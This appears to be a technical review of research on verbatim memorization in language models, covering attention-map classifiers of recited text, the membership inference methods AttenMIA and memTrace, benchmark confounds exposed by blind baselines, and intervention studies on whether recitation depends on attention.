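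*Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) fine-tuned models with a loss that gave more weight to tokens with high TF-IDF scores. This reduced recitation, although one might expect it to have the opposite effect if rare words drive memorization. In one example, a model trained with the ordinary loss recited a passage when given a 32-token prefix, while the model trained with the weighted loss wrote something different on the same topic.

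However, the weighted loss changes how strongly the model is trained to predict rare words, not how useful they are as cues. It also gives less weight to common words, which must all be correct for exact recitation. The result therefore doesn't rule out that rare words in the prefix act as cues. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* investigates this possibility by intervening on the model.

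### A comparison that would settle the question

For attention to rare tokens to be a signature of recitation, it would have to increase when the model recites. One simple measure is the share of a head's non-sink attention that goes to the five rarest tokens in the prefix:

R = (sum of the weights on the five rarest tokens) / (1 − s)

where s is the sink mass, and a sink doesn't count as one of the five. With 50 tokens in the prefix, a head that spreads its attention evenly would have an R of about 0.10. If head 2 in layer 1 had an R of 0.40 on both memorized and non-memorized passages, it would clearly prefer rare tokens, but its attention would reveal nothing about recitation.

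Comparing different passages would require matching them for predictability, proportion of code, formatting, and the position and rarity of their rarest tokens. A cleaner method would be to compare two models on the same passages. A researcher could split a set of previously unseen passages in half and fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each half until it recites that half. Each passage would then have one model that recites it and one that doesn't, both given the same prefix tokens. If R were consistently higher in the model that had memorized the passage, the difference could not come from the text.

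GPT-Neo 125M has 144 heads, so a few would probably show a difference by chance. The researcher would therefore have to choose the head on some passages and test it on others. They would also have to report results for prose and code separately, because a difference found only in code might reflect better copying of variable names.

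## Classifying attention maps of recited text

Dentan and colleagues trained image classifiers on attention weights to find out which patterns separate memorized text from other text, rather than choosing patterns such as entropy, saturation or attention to rare tokens in advance. The classifiers classified about 90% of passages correctly. For memorized passages that don't repeat themselves, the most informative attention weights were those on the few tokens just before the current one, in the model's last layers. However, the classes contained different kinds of text, so the classifiers may have detected the kind of text rather than whether it was being recited.

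### Attention maps as images

For a 64-token passage, the attention rows of one head form a 64-by-64 map with zeros above the diagonal. A line break shows up as a vertical bar because many later tokens attend to it, and repeated text shows up as diagonal lines. If a phrase moves elsewhere in the passage, its pattern moves with it. Convolutional networks suit these maps because they slide small filters across an image and can detect a pattern wherever it occurs.

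Pythia 12B has 36 layers with 40 heads each, so every passage produces 1,440 attention maps. Dentan and colleagues combined the maps within each layer, leaving 36 per passage. Half of their classifiers used the highest weight any head gave to each pair of positions, and the other half used the average across heads.

This pooling hides how sharp the individual heads are. If ten heads each put 0.97 of their weight on a different token, the map of highest weights has ten values of 0.97 in one row and looks diffuse, although all ten heads are saturated. Averaging has a similar effect. If two heads have zero entropy but attend to different tokens, their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats. How well a classifier performs on these maps therefore doesn't show whether individual heads attend more sharply during recitation.

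The memorized passages came from the public list for Pythia. Each class had 4,000 training maps and 2,000 test maps. Dentan and colleagues trained eight small networks with different settings for each of three models (Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B), and tested them after each of three passes over the training data. This produced 144,000 predictions per class from at most 6,000 different passages, so the results are less precise than they would be with 144,000 independent predictions.

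### From four classes to three

The study began with an earlier classification by Prashanth and colleagues, who sorted memorized sequences into three groups. Sequences with at least six copies in the training data are "recited". Of the rest, those that follow a simple repeating or counting template are "reconstructed", and all others are "recollected". Recollected sequences made up 11.34% of what Pythia 12B had memorized. They are the most puzzling group because the model apparently learned them from very few copies.

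The classifiers labelled only 67% of recollected text correctly. They assigned 18% to the reconstructed class, 9% to the recited class and 6% to non-memorized text. Dentan and colleagues scored each class by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the class that the classifier finds and the share of its assignments to the class that are correct. Recollected text had the lowest F1 score of the four classes, 64.7%.

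Examples from Prashanth and colleagues suggest why. Much of the recollected code follows templates that their rules don't cover, and the recollected prose is often legal or religious text that probably appears elsewhere in the training data in slightly different wording.

Dentan and colleagues then compared 54 ways of dividing memorized text, based on the number of copies, the predictability of the continuation and whether the text was code. The best division had only two memorized classes, *guessed* and *recalled*. A passage is guessed if it follows a simple template or if at least about half of its continuation matches its prefix, either as words in the same order (possibly with gaps) or as three-word sequences. All other memorized passages are recalled. ROUGE, a standard family of text-overlap scores, measures the match between continuation and prefix.

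With non-memorized text as the third class, the lowest F1 score rose to 89.0%. The table shows this division and some others from an appendix to the extended version of Dentan and colleagues' paper. Every division also includes a non-memorized class.

| How memorized text is divided | Total classes | Lowest F1 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed; all other | 3 | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Simple templates; all other | 3 | 87.7% | 90.7% |
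| More than 5 copies; all other | 3 | 80.8% | 85.1% |
| Code; all other | 3 | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| Up to 50 copies; code; all other | 4 | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Recited; reconstructed; recollected | 4 | 64.7% | 79.6% |

The ranking depends on comparing divisions by their lowest F1 score. By mean F1, the older division beats the four-class division with the best lowest score, and the simple template rule beats the guessed class. The guessed class's lead is also small compared with the noise. Some of the 54 divisions split the text identically under different names, yet their scores differ by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while the top two divisions are only 1.3 points apart. The results support separating repetitive text from the rest but give little evidence about exactly where to draw the line.

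Dentan and colleagues also conclude that having many copies in the training data doesn't produce a distinct kind of memorization, but this conclusion is too strong. A classifier that only had to separate memorized text at a threshold of five copies still reached 80.8%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The text on either side of that threshold may differ in other ways, such as how often it follows a template, but the result doesn't show that the number of copies makes no difference.

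### What the errors show

Here is how the classifiers labelled each of the three classes, as percentages of the 144,000 predictions per class.

| True class | Labelled non-memorized | Labelled guessed | Labelled recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized | 89.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Guessed | 2.4% | 91.0% | 6.5% |
| Recalled | 4.3% | 6.9% | 88.8% |

The classifiers missed few memorized passages, but they labelled 10.2% of non-memorized passages as guessed or recalled. That would be a serious problem for a detector, because most text is not memorized. If 100 passages in a collection of 10,000 were memorized, half guessed and half recalled, then at these error rates the classifiers would flag about 97 of them and about 1,010 of the other 9,900. Fewer than one in eleven flagged passages would be memorized.

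The high score for guessed text is weak evidence about memorization. Anyone can tell a guessed passage from a recalled one by comparing its prefix with its continuation, without looking at attention. Guessable text is also easy to separate from the non-memorized class, because most of it passes the greedy test, which leaves little of it in that class. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising repetition alone. In the four-class version, the classifiers labelled reconstructed text as non-memorized in only 149 of 144,000 predictions.

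The comparison between recalled and non-memorized text is more informative, since the two are harder to tell apart by repetition. The classifiers mistook each for the other only about 4% of the time. That is impressive if the two classes contain similar text, but Dentan and colleagues did not match them for content.

"Guessed" is also a rough label. A passage can repeat half of its prefix and still contain details that the model could only have learned in training. A common phrase can also be easy to guess without repeating anything, such as "United States of America", an example from Tiwari and colleagues. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used a more direct test. It removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data of a one-billion-parameter model, then trained a new version to see whether it could still complete them. Any sequence that the new model can still complete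 is guessable in a stronger sense, although near copies may remain in the data.

### Locating the decisive attention

To find out which attention weights the classifiers used, Dentan and colleagues traced each decision back to the maps in four steps:

1. For each passage and each class, they calculated how strongly an increase in each attention weight would raise the classifier's score for that class. They used guided backpropagation, a version of the usual gradient calculation that discards negative signals at every layer of the classifier.
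2. They subtracted the average influence on the wrong classes from the influence on the correct class. If a weight has an influence of 0.8 on the correct class and 0.5 and 0.3 on the other two, the result is 0.4. This removes features common to all classes, such as the attention that tokens pay to themselves.
3. They set negative results to zero and divided the rest by the largest value for the passage.
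4. They multiplied each result by the actual attention weight, took the highest value across the heads of each layer, and averaged over all the passages in the class and all the classifiers.

In Pythia 12B, the early layers were most important for guessed text, with a peak at layer 6 of 36. The decisive weights formed diagonal lines in which later tokens attended to matching places in the prefix. Layers 7 to 9 showed the same pattern. One example is a series of drawing commands that differ only in their numbers, so each line can be copied from the one above with a small change.

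Induction heads would produce diagonals like these. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tests for these heads with a string of random tokens repeated once and finds 13 to 15 induction heads in standard models with 1.7 billion parameters. A model is very unlikely to have memorized a random string, so a diagonal is poor evidence that a model is reciting memorized text, though it is good evidence of repetition.

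For recalled text, layer importance peaked at the last layer, and layers 31 to 35 looked similar. The decisive weights were just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it. For non-memorized text, the middle layers were the most important.

These results describe the classifiers' decisions, which may not match how the language model works. The middle layers helped the classifiers identify non-memorized text. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the model needs these layers more for such text, but that doesn't follow. The final step also multiplies by the attention weight, so it favours positions that receive heavy attention in general, which may include nearby tokens. Dentan and colleagues do not report how much more attention the preceding tokens receive in recalled text than in non-memorized text.

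### Early layers, late layers

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about where memorization happens. Stoehr and colleagues found signs of it in the lower layers, including the head that prefers rare tokens, while Menta and colleagues reduced recitation by bypassing attention in the last layers. Dentan and colleagues propose that the two groups were studying different kinds of text, with the lower layers handling guessed text, which needs only simple copying, and the last layers handling recalled text. On this view, the first study found signs of memorization in the lower layers because so much of its dataset was code.

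*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* found that tokens in the prefix encode only some of the words in the continuation, and that the model fills in the others using its general language ability. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the model fills in these other words by attending to neighbouring tokens in its last layers.

The weakest part of this explanation is the step from code to guessed text, because much code doesn't repeat its prefix. Code was also a much less natural class for the classifiers, whose lowest F1 score was 75.6% for code and 89.0% for guessed text. The share of code in a dataset therefore doesn't measure how much of the dataset a model could guess.

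A more recent result is also hard to reconcile with the proposal. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* excluded code and repeating sequences, which should remove most guessable text. It estimated how much the parameters in each layer contributed to learning the remaining sequences, and the lower layers still contributed the most. The study used only 32 sequences per class but covered several sizes of Pythia.

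Both results could be right, because they measure different things. The lower layers might store much of what the model needs to recall a passage, while the last layers show the clearest difference in attention when the model produces it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) concludes that memorization is probably spread widely through a model, but links recitation to particular directions in the weights of some early and some late layers. The proposal that early layers handle guessing and late layers handle recall is therefore too simple.

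### Neighbouring tokens as a separate signal

If recall does shift attention towards neighbouring tokens, the shift could leave entropy unchanged. For example, an attention row over 50 positions with 0.90 of its weight on one token and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 0.71, whether that token is the previous word or a name 40 tokens back.

A shift of attention towards neighbouring tokens can even raise entropy. If a head goes from placing 0.95 of its attention on one distant token to splitting it evenly between the five preceding tokens, its entropy rises from 0.39 to 1.61 and it is no longer saturated. The lower entropy that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured in Pythia-2.8B therefore neither confirms nor contradicts such a shift.

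A simple way to measure the shift is the share of non-sink attention that goes to the k preceding tokens:

N = (sum of the weights on the k preceding tokens) / (1 − s)

where s is the sink mass, and sinks among the preceding tokens don't count. With k = 5, the head in the example above would go from an N close to 0 to an N of 1.

Attention to neighbours can also compete with attention to rare words in the prefix. Once the model has written five tokens, the five preceding tokens lie outside the prefix. If N is 0.8, at most 0.2 of the head's non-sink attention can go to the prefix, including its rare tokens. A model could still use both signals in different heads or layers, for example by picking up a rare cue in its early layers and relying on neighbouring tokens in its last layers.

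A shift in attention towards neighbouring tokens might also explain some of the cross-head agreement that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found. If more heads put nearly all their attention on the previous token when the model recites, agreement will rise even if none of them is retrieving a distinctive cue.

### What the classifiers may have learned instead

The paper's examples of each class are different kinds of text. The non-memorized passage is abstract philosophical prose, the recalled one comes from a news article with 783 copies, and the two guessed ones are code. A classifier could detect these differences from line breaks and punctuation alone. Dentan and colleagues suggest that line breaks attract attention because they help the model track its position in the text. But line breaks can also act as attention sinks, in which case the vertical bars would mainly reflect the formatting.

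The scores are some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. If the classifiers had only learned to distinguish code from prose, the division based on code should have scored highest, but it scored well below the one based on guessed text. This doesn't rule out subtler differences in genre between recalled and non-memorized passages, because the 54 divisions are different ways of labelling memorized text, and none compares it with non-memorized text of the same kind.

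The maps also include the prefix, which makes up half of the rows and about a quarter of the visible weights. A classifier might recognise boilerplate from those rows alone. For non-memorized passages, the maps seem to cover the original text rather than the model's own output, which further weakens the comparison.

A simple control would be to replace each attention map with a grid that marks only line breaks, punctuation and pairs of identical tokens. If a classifier trained on these grids did nearly as well, the attention weights would add little. A stronger control would be the same two-model comparison as for rare tokens, testing whether the classifier can tell the models apart. Dentan and colleagues call their method indirect and suggest disrupting attention separately for guessed and recalled text.

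The labels may contain some errors too. *Don't Forget!* could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences it sampled from the public list, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Mislabelled passages would usually lower the classifiers' scores, so they can't easily explain the good results.

The three-class division ranked first in all three Pythia models, with lowest F1 scores of 88.4%, 88.9% and 89.2% from the smallest model to the largest. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on model size, but the models share an architecture and training data, so a quirk of either could appear in all three.

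## Attention as a sign that a text was in the training data

The most impressive results for attention come from membership inference, the task of working out whether a text was in a model's training data. The recent methods AttenMIA and memTrace use a model's internal states to separate members from non-members, and AttenMIA does so almost perfectly on one benchmark. However, much of this success probably comes from differences between the member and non-member texts themselves, and even a real membership signal would be weak evidence of recitation.

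Models can't recite most members, the texts that were in their training data. In Cooper and colleagues' test, OLMo 2 32B recited 0.74% of training passages. If attention entropy were one nat lower on those passages and unchanged on the others, the average over members would fall by only 0.007 nats. A sizeable difference between members and non-members must therefore come mostly from text that the model can't recite.

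Both methods also record attention while the model reads a complete text, so for most texts in the training data, the attention rows show how the model processes words it often wouldn't have generated itself.

### What AttenMIA measures

Zaree and colleagues first measured concentration directly, as the divergence of each attention row from a uniform one, averaged over all rows and heads in a layer. They tested OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia excerpts. Excerpts from the training data scored higher than other excerpts in every layer, though the gap was small in some layers. They attribute the gap to memorization, but slightly heavier attention to sinks would also raise the score.

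The AttenMIA classifier doesn't use this measure. It relies on two other kinds of feature:

- Cross-layer features compare each head's attention map with the map of the head that has the same number in the next layer. They include the correlation between the two maps, the size of the difference between them, and how far the average attended position moves.
- Perturbation features measure how much the attention rows change when the researcher drops some tokens, replaces some with unrelated ones, or puts an unrelated text in front.

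AttenMIA's perturbation and cross-layer features do not measure how concentrated attention is. If a head moves 0.95 of its weight from one token to another after a perturbation, the perturbation feature changes a lot, although the entropy of the row stays the same. The cross-layer features are also hard to interpret because heads are numbered arbitrarily. A high correlation between head 5 in one layer and head 5 in the next may only mean that both attend to the same sink. AttenMIA's accuracy is therefore not evidence that attention is more concentrated when the model reads text from its training data.

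The paper also gives opposite accounts of how perturbations affect attention. Zaree and colleagues report that dropping tokens shifts members' attention more than non-members', and explain that the change turns a member into a non-member. Two pages later, they write that non-members' attention shifts more. Both could be true, since the first result comes from OPT-6.7B on WikiMIA and the second from Pythia-1.4B on scientific papers, with different measures of change. A classifier can use a difference in either direction, but an explanation based on memorization should predict the direction.

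### Accuracy and text length

Membership studies usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, many studies add a stricter figure, the share of members a method detects when its threshold wrongly flags only 1% of non-members.

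On WikiMIA, the cross-layer version of AttenMIA's average AUC over five models fell from 0.990 for texts of 32 tokens to 0.979 at 64 tokens and 0.948 at 128. The share of members it detected at a 1% false positive rate fell much more steeply, from 87.3% to 70.1% and then 48.9%. The best competing method, ReCaLL, detected 15% to 18% of members at each length.

Zaree and colleagues suggest that signs of memorization are more concentrated in short texts and that longer texts add noise. However, models recite more when given a longer prefix.

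The decline may also be due to a smaller benchmark at 128 tokens. Most of the detection rates for competing methods are multiples of 1/375 at 32 tokens and of 1/99 at 128, which suggests that the benchmark has roughly a quarter as many members at the longer length. AttenMIA learns from labelled examples, so it would probably do worse with fewer of them. With about 100 non-members, a 1% false positive rate allows only one mistake, which makes the stricter figure very noisy.

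### Classifiers that never see the model

A more basic problem with WikiMIA is that anyone could tell many of its members from its non-members by looking for a year. Members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with "blind" methods, which classify a text without querying the language model. A rule that checked whether the latest date in an excerpt was before 2023 detected 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack at the time. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, detected 94.7%.

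Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently trained a similar classifier in *SoK* and found that "2014", "2022" and "2023" were among its most useful words. The classifier's AUC can be compared with AttenMIA's on the same benchmark.

| Text length | AttenMIA, cross-layer features | Bag of words, no model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| 128 tokens | 0.948 | 0.994 |

AttenMIA does no better than counting words at 32 tokens and clearly worse at 128. It also trains on labelled texts from the benchmark, so it can learn any effect that text from an unfamiliar year has on the attention maps. Simpler attacks that set a threshold on the model's loss can't adapt to the benchmark like this, so the comparison favours AttenMIA.

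Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, showed that an attack can succeed on WikiMIA without detecting membership. They tested Min-K%, which scores a text by its least probable tokens, on Pythia models. Its AUC was about 0.7 on WikiMIA but about 0.5 when members and non-members came from the same period of Wikipedia. When they replaced the WikiMIA members with Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on, so that neither group contained members, the AUC was still 0.7. Repeating this swap with AttenMIA would be easy and informative, but Zaree and colleagues report neither this test nor a blind baseline.

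Removing dates isn't enough to fix such benchmarks. Das and colleagues also examined Project Gutenberg books whose members and non-members had similar publication dates. Project Gutenberg had changed the format of its prefaces between the collection of the two groups, for example by replacing ".htm" with ".html" in links. A blind method that exploited these changes detected 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack. In all, blind methods beat the best reported results on eight benchmarks. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the newer text and image benchmarks it examined.

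*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a simulation with differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how well any membership attack can perform. When the non-members came from a different distribution than the members, an attack appeared to exceed this limit. The excess must have come from the difference in the data, not from the model.

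### Overlap between members and non-members

A fairer test takes both groups from a dataset that its creators already split at random. Duan, Suri and colleagues did this with the Pile in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using training texts as members and test texts as non-members. Across models of up to 12 billion parameters, none of the five attacks they tested had an AUC above 0.6, except on code from GitHub. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards, the best AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Das and colleagues got 0.799 on a dataset of this kind without using a language model.

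Duan and colleagues give two reasons why it is so hard to detect whether a text was actually in a model's training data. Models see most of their training text only about once, and supposedly unseen text often overlaps with it. In the average Wikipedia sample from outside the Pile's training data, about a third of seven-word sequences also occur somewhere in that data.

The MIMIR benchmark, by Duan and colleagues, includes versions that leave out non-members (texts that weren't in the training data) if they overlap too much with the training data. The strictest version removes any non-member that shares more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. Because this filter applies only to non-members, those that remain are unusually original, and the two groups no longer match. On biomedical papers from PubMed Central, the filter raised the AUC of a simple loss attack on Pythia-12B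 from 0.506 to 0.780. Duan and colleagues warn against treating the filtered versions as an ordinary membership test.

AttenMIA also scored well on MIMIR. Zaree and colleagues don't state which version they used, but their results for a perplexity attack offer a clue. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity attack and a loss attack rank texts identically and should have the same AUC. The table compares the two attacks on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model (Duan and colleagues used its deduplicated version), and includes the bag-of-words classifier that Meeus and colleagues trained on the strictly filtered texts.

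| Source of texts | Loss attack, lightly filtered (Duan) | Perplexity attack (Zaree) | Bag of words, strictly filtered (Meeus) | AttenMIA, perturbation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile CC) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| arXiv | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| PubMed Central | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
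| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Zaree and colleagues probably used a strictly filtered version of the texts, because their perplexity attack did far better than the equivalent loss attack did on the lightly filtered texts. AttenMIA also did best on the kinds of text that the bag-of-words classifier could separate most easily, as one would expect if AttenMIA relied on the same differences as the classifier.

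AttenMIA beat the bag-of-words classifier on every subset. That could reflect some real membership signal, but word counts capture only the simplest differences between texts, so AttenMIA may instead be detecting subtler ones. A fair blind baseline would give AttenMIA's classifier attention maps from a model that had not trained on the Pile.

### The deduplication test

Zaree and colleagues also tried AttenMIA on versions of Pythia trained on the Pile with duplicate texts removed. Models memorize repeated texts more readily, so deduplication should weaken a signal that depends on memorization. With perturbation features, however, the AUC changed by no more than 0.01, staying at about 0.99 on GitHub and 0.71 on Hacker News, a discussion site. Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication is an inadequate defence against their attack.

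A simpler explanation is that the attack doesn't depend much on memorization. The date, topic and originality of a text are the same whether the model trained on one copy or a hundred, so deduplication wouldn't affect a classifier that relies on them. Duan and colleagues found that deduplication did reduce attack success on their more closely matched texts.

This isn't decisive, because most of the sampled members may have had few copies even before deduplication. The detection rates at 1% false positives also changed more than the AUC. On GitHub, the cross-layer version's rate fell from 60.1% to 43.0% with the 6.9-billion-parameter model but rose from 60.7% to 68.7% with the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Because these changes go in opposite directions, they look more like noise than an effect of deduplication.

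### memTrace and the more difficult benchmark

In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) respond to these critiques by arguing that earlier attacks failed because they used only a model's output, and that its internal states may show signs of membership. Their method, memTrace, extracts 2,085 features from Pythia-1B and uses them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Of these, 705 describe attention, 650 describe prediction confidence, and most of the others track how the hidden states change from layer to layer.

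The attention features include each head's entropy and its "focus", which is its largest weight averaged over rows. Both are closely related to the measures used for recitation. Makhija and colleagues report that selected heads had lower entropy and higher focus on members. They don't say how many heads showed this or how large the difference was. With so many heads, some would differ by chance, and others may have had higher entropy on members.

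memTrace had an average AUC of 0.85 across the main benchmarks. The attention features were the most important group for GitHub and the second most important, after prediction confidence, for the other datasets. But Makhija and colleagues don't report how well attention works alone, so the 0.85 can't be credited to it.

The two methods gave different results about where the signal lies. When memTrace used features from one layer at a time, it did best with the middle layers of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Zaree and colleagues found usable information in every layer of Pythia-1.4B and got the best results by combining all 24. For recalled text, by contrast, Dentan and colleagues found that the last layers were the most informative.

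memTrace's choice of data makes it harder to dismiss than AttenMIA. Makhija and colleagues used a lightly filtered version of MIMIR, which removes only non-members with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences. Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of only 0.516 on its Wikipedia texts and 0.497 on Hacker News. With Pythia-1B, memTrace had 0.89 and 0.82. Differences in date or topic that show up in common words therefore can't explain its success.

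However, Makhija and colleagues also ran memTrace on LLaMA-7B, which works as an accidental control. Meta assembled LLaMA's training data separately, so the Pile's random split between training and test texts did not affect which of them LLaMA saw. A real membership detector should therefore have an AUC close to 0.5 with LLaMA on these labels. Instead, memTrace reached 0.90 on Wikipedia, 0.85 on Hacker News and 0.78 on GitHub, the highest AUC among the seven models on each dataset.

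This strongly suggests that memTrace detects some property of the texts, or of how the researchers prepared them, rather than whether the model trained on them. Makhija and colleagues present the result as evidence that the method works across architectures. The property is unclear, because a bag-of-words classifier separates the two groups so poorly. It could be a difference in length, formatting or the batches in which the model processed the texts.

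The other checks in the paper don't resolve this. On the GitHub data, when Makhija and colleagues limited non-members' overlap with the training data to 20%, the AUC with Pythia-1B rose from 0.73 to 0.84. They conclude that overlap makes members harder to detect. But the stricter filter also makes the non-members more unusual, so a classifier that only recognised unusual text would improve too.

They also tested memTrace on texts after another language model had replaced about 15% of the words. With Pythia-1B, it recognised only 14.6% of the altered Wikipedia members. This is some evidence that the classifier doesn't rely purely on topic, because the altered texts kept their topics. But the substitutions probably also made the wording less predictable, which would affect the confidence features even if the original had not been in the training data.

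### Unequal numbers of tokens

Several of the features depend on text length. On Zaree and colleagues' divergence measure, a head that puts all its weight on one position in every row scores about 0.05 higher on a text with 5% more tokens, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over the visible positions scores about 1 at any length. Longer texts therefore score as more concentrated, but only in heads whose attention is already sharp.

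Some features in the AttenMIA classifier are even more sensitive to text length. One divides the size of the difference between two attention maps by T², where T is the number of tokens in the text. If a head attends to different tokens in the next layer, the difference itself grows roughly with the square root of T, so 5% more tokens would lower the feature by about 7%. The average attended position also tends to move further in a longer text. A classifier with hundreds of such features could easily infer a text's length.

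This would inflate the results only if members and non-members had different lengths. WikiMIA groups its excerpts by length, which should limit the problem. In MIMIR, Duan and colleagues took documents of more than 100 words and cut them off at 200, so token counts can vary by a factor of two or more. Code and mathematical notation also tend to have more tokens per word than prose.

Makhija and colleagues excluded padding tokens, which fill out short texts in a batch, and cut most texts off at 512 tokens. These steps don't make the texts equally long. memTrace uses attention entropy and the average distance between a token and the positions it attends to, both of which tend to rise with text length.

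Neither paper gives token counts for the two groups, so the direction of any bias is unknown, and the bias could even hide a real difference. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens would remove the problem, and a classifier trained only on token counts would show how serious the problem had been.

### A test on generated text

Only one experiment in the two papers comes close to testing for recitation. Zaree and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with 14,000 short prefixes from web pages and had it write 256 more tokens for each. They used ROUGE-L, a score for words shared in the same order, to measure how closely each continuation matched the original page. Then they took the 1,000 best and 1,000 worst matches and checked how well AttenMIA's scores predicted the degree of overlap.

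The correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best alternative, which combines the model's perplexity with how well the text compresses. Leaving out the middle 12,000 continuations probably increased both correlations. Zaree and colleagues don't explain which texts they used to train the classifier for GPT-2, whose training data OpenAI never released.

AttenMIA's two examples are an alphabetical list of countries and the standard footer of a website-hosting service. Both are boilerplate that appears on many web pages, so the attack may have detected only the type of text. A high ROUGE-L score also doesn't require an exact copy. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) found that complex membership attacks were only marginally better than a simple likelihood ranking at picking the right continuation, though some helped confirm the choice afterwards.

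### Tests with randomly inserted texts

The cleanest way to avoid these problems is to decide at random which texts go into the training data. Meeus and colleagues used artificial sequences that researchers had inserted into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Other sequences from the same generator served as non-members. When each inserted sequence appeared 1,000 times in the training data, an attack that compared CroissantLLM's loss with another model's had an AUC of 0.70. A probe of CroissantLLM's internal states had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

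That probe didn't use attention maps, so AttenMIA and memTrace might not fail as it did. Its failure still shows that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better result, even for text the model has seen many times.

No one appears to have tested either attention method on randomly inserted text, although suitable models now exist. *Hubble* (2025) introduced a set of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some were trained on data with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted different numbers of times, while matching standard models were trained without the insertions. Researchers could use these models to make the same two-model comparison as for rare tokens, without any fine-tuning.

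This design could also separate membership from recitation. Some inserted passages would be members that the model can't recite, while those with many copies would be more likely to pass the greedy test. If attention became sharper only on the second group, the change would be tied to recitation. If attention became equally sharp on both, the change would at most be a sign of membership.

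## Removing or freezing attention to test whether recitation needs it

Sharp attention could accompany recitation without helping to produce it. For example, if predictable text sharpens attention, most recited passages will have sharp attention rows even if the model would recite them just as well with flatter ones. Measuring attention on more passages can't settle whether recitation needs sharp attention, but a researcher can test this by changing the attention while keeping the passage the same, then checking whether the model still recites it.

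Damaging a model's attention makes it worse at predicting all text, so it also recites less. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that removing heads at random reduced recitation about as much as careful pruning did. A drop in recitation is therefore informative only if the same intervention does less harm to the model's predictions on new text that it had predicted equally confidently.

### Pairs of models that differ in a few passages

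In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts chose which passages a model would memorize. They continued training partly trained Pythia models in two versions, a control on the original data and a treatment on the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The passages came from 100 texts published after the Pile was collected, including news, code and Wikipedia articles, and from shuffled versions of those texts.

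This produces the kind of model pair needed for a clean comparison of attention. Huang and colleagues used the pairs for interventions but did not compare attention entropy between the two models. They also found that the control model could correctly predict about a quarter of the tokens that the treatment model recited, so many tokens in a recited passage don't depend on memorization of that passage.

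### Tracing recited tokens to the prefix

To find out which parts of the prefix matter, Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden state of one prefix token in one layer with a hidden state from an unrelated text. If the model then predicted a different next token, the original prediction had depended on that state.

Only some of the recited tokens depended on the prefix, and their share fell as the continuation went on. Others depended on grammatical structure, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one. In passages without a clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more of the prefix, particularly its relatively rare tokens.

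This is better evidence for rare trigger tokens than the attention weights of a single head, because it comes from an intervention. But most of the dependencies involved the middle layers, where a token's hidden state already contains information from earlier tokens, so replacing a rare word's state removes that information too.

Changing the words of a prefix gave less consistent results. Pythia 6.9B can recite the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which Mr and Mrs Dursley of Privet Drive are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". It still produced those words when the family was renamed Slytherin and moved to number twenty-one, and when Privet Drive was changed to Oak Street. When the family was renamed Kingsley and the address stayed the same, it wrote about a baby boy instead. Whether "Dursley" counts as a trigger token therefore depends on the replacement.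 This is one famous sentence with a very short continuation, but it suggests that a test of trigger tokens should try several replacements for each word.

Huang and colleagues also copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model. This could make the control model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. They then checked how often the copied states still worked when the control model used its own attention or feed-forward component in that layer. In most layers, it still produced the memorized token in more than half of the cases where the treatment model's component had succeeded. The figure was only about 30% for attention in layers 1 and 4 and for the feed-forward networks in layers 1 and 3. Attention in at least two layers had therefore apparently learned something about the passages.

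### Memorizing with frozen attention

Huang and colleagues tested whether attention weights have to change for a model to memorize a passage. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model in three ways: with all its weights trainable, with only the feed-forward networks trainable, and with only the attention heads trainable. They measured memorization by prompting the model with many prefixes of 8 to 64 tokens from each passage and recording the longest exact continuation.

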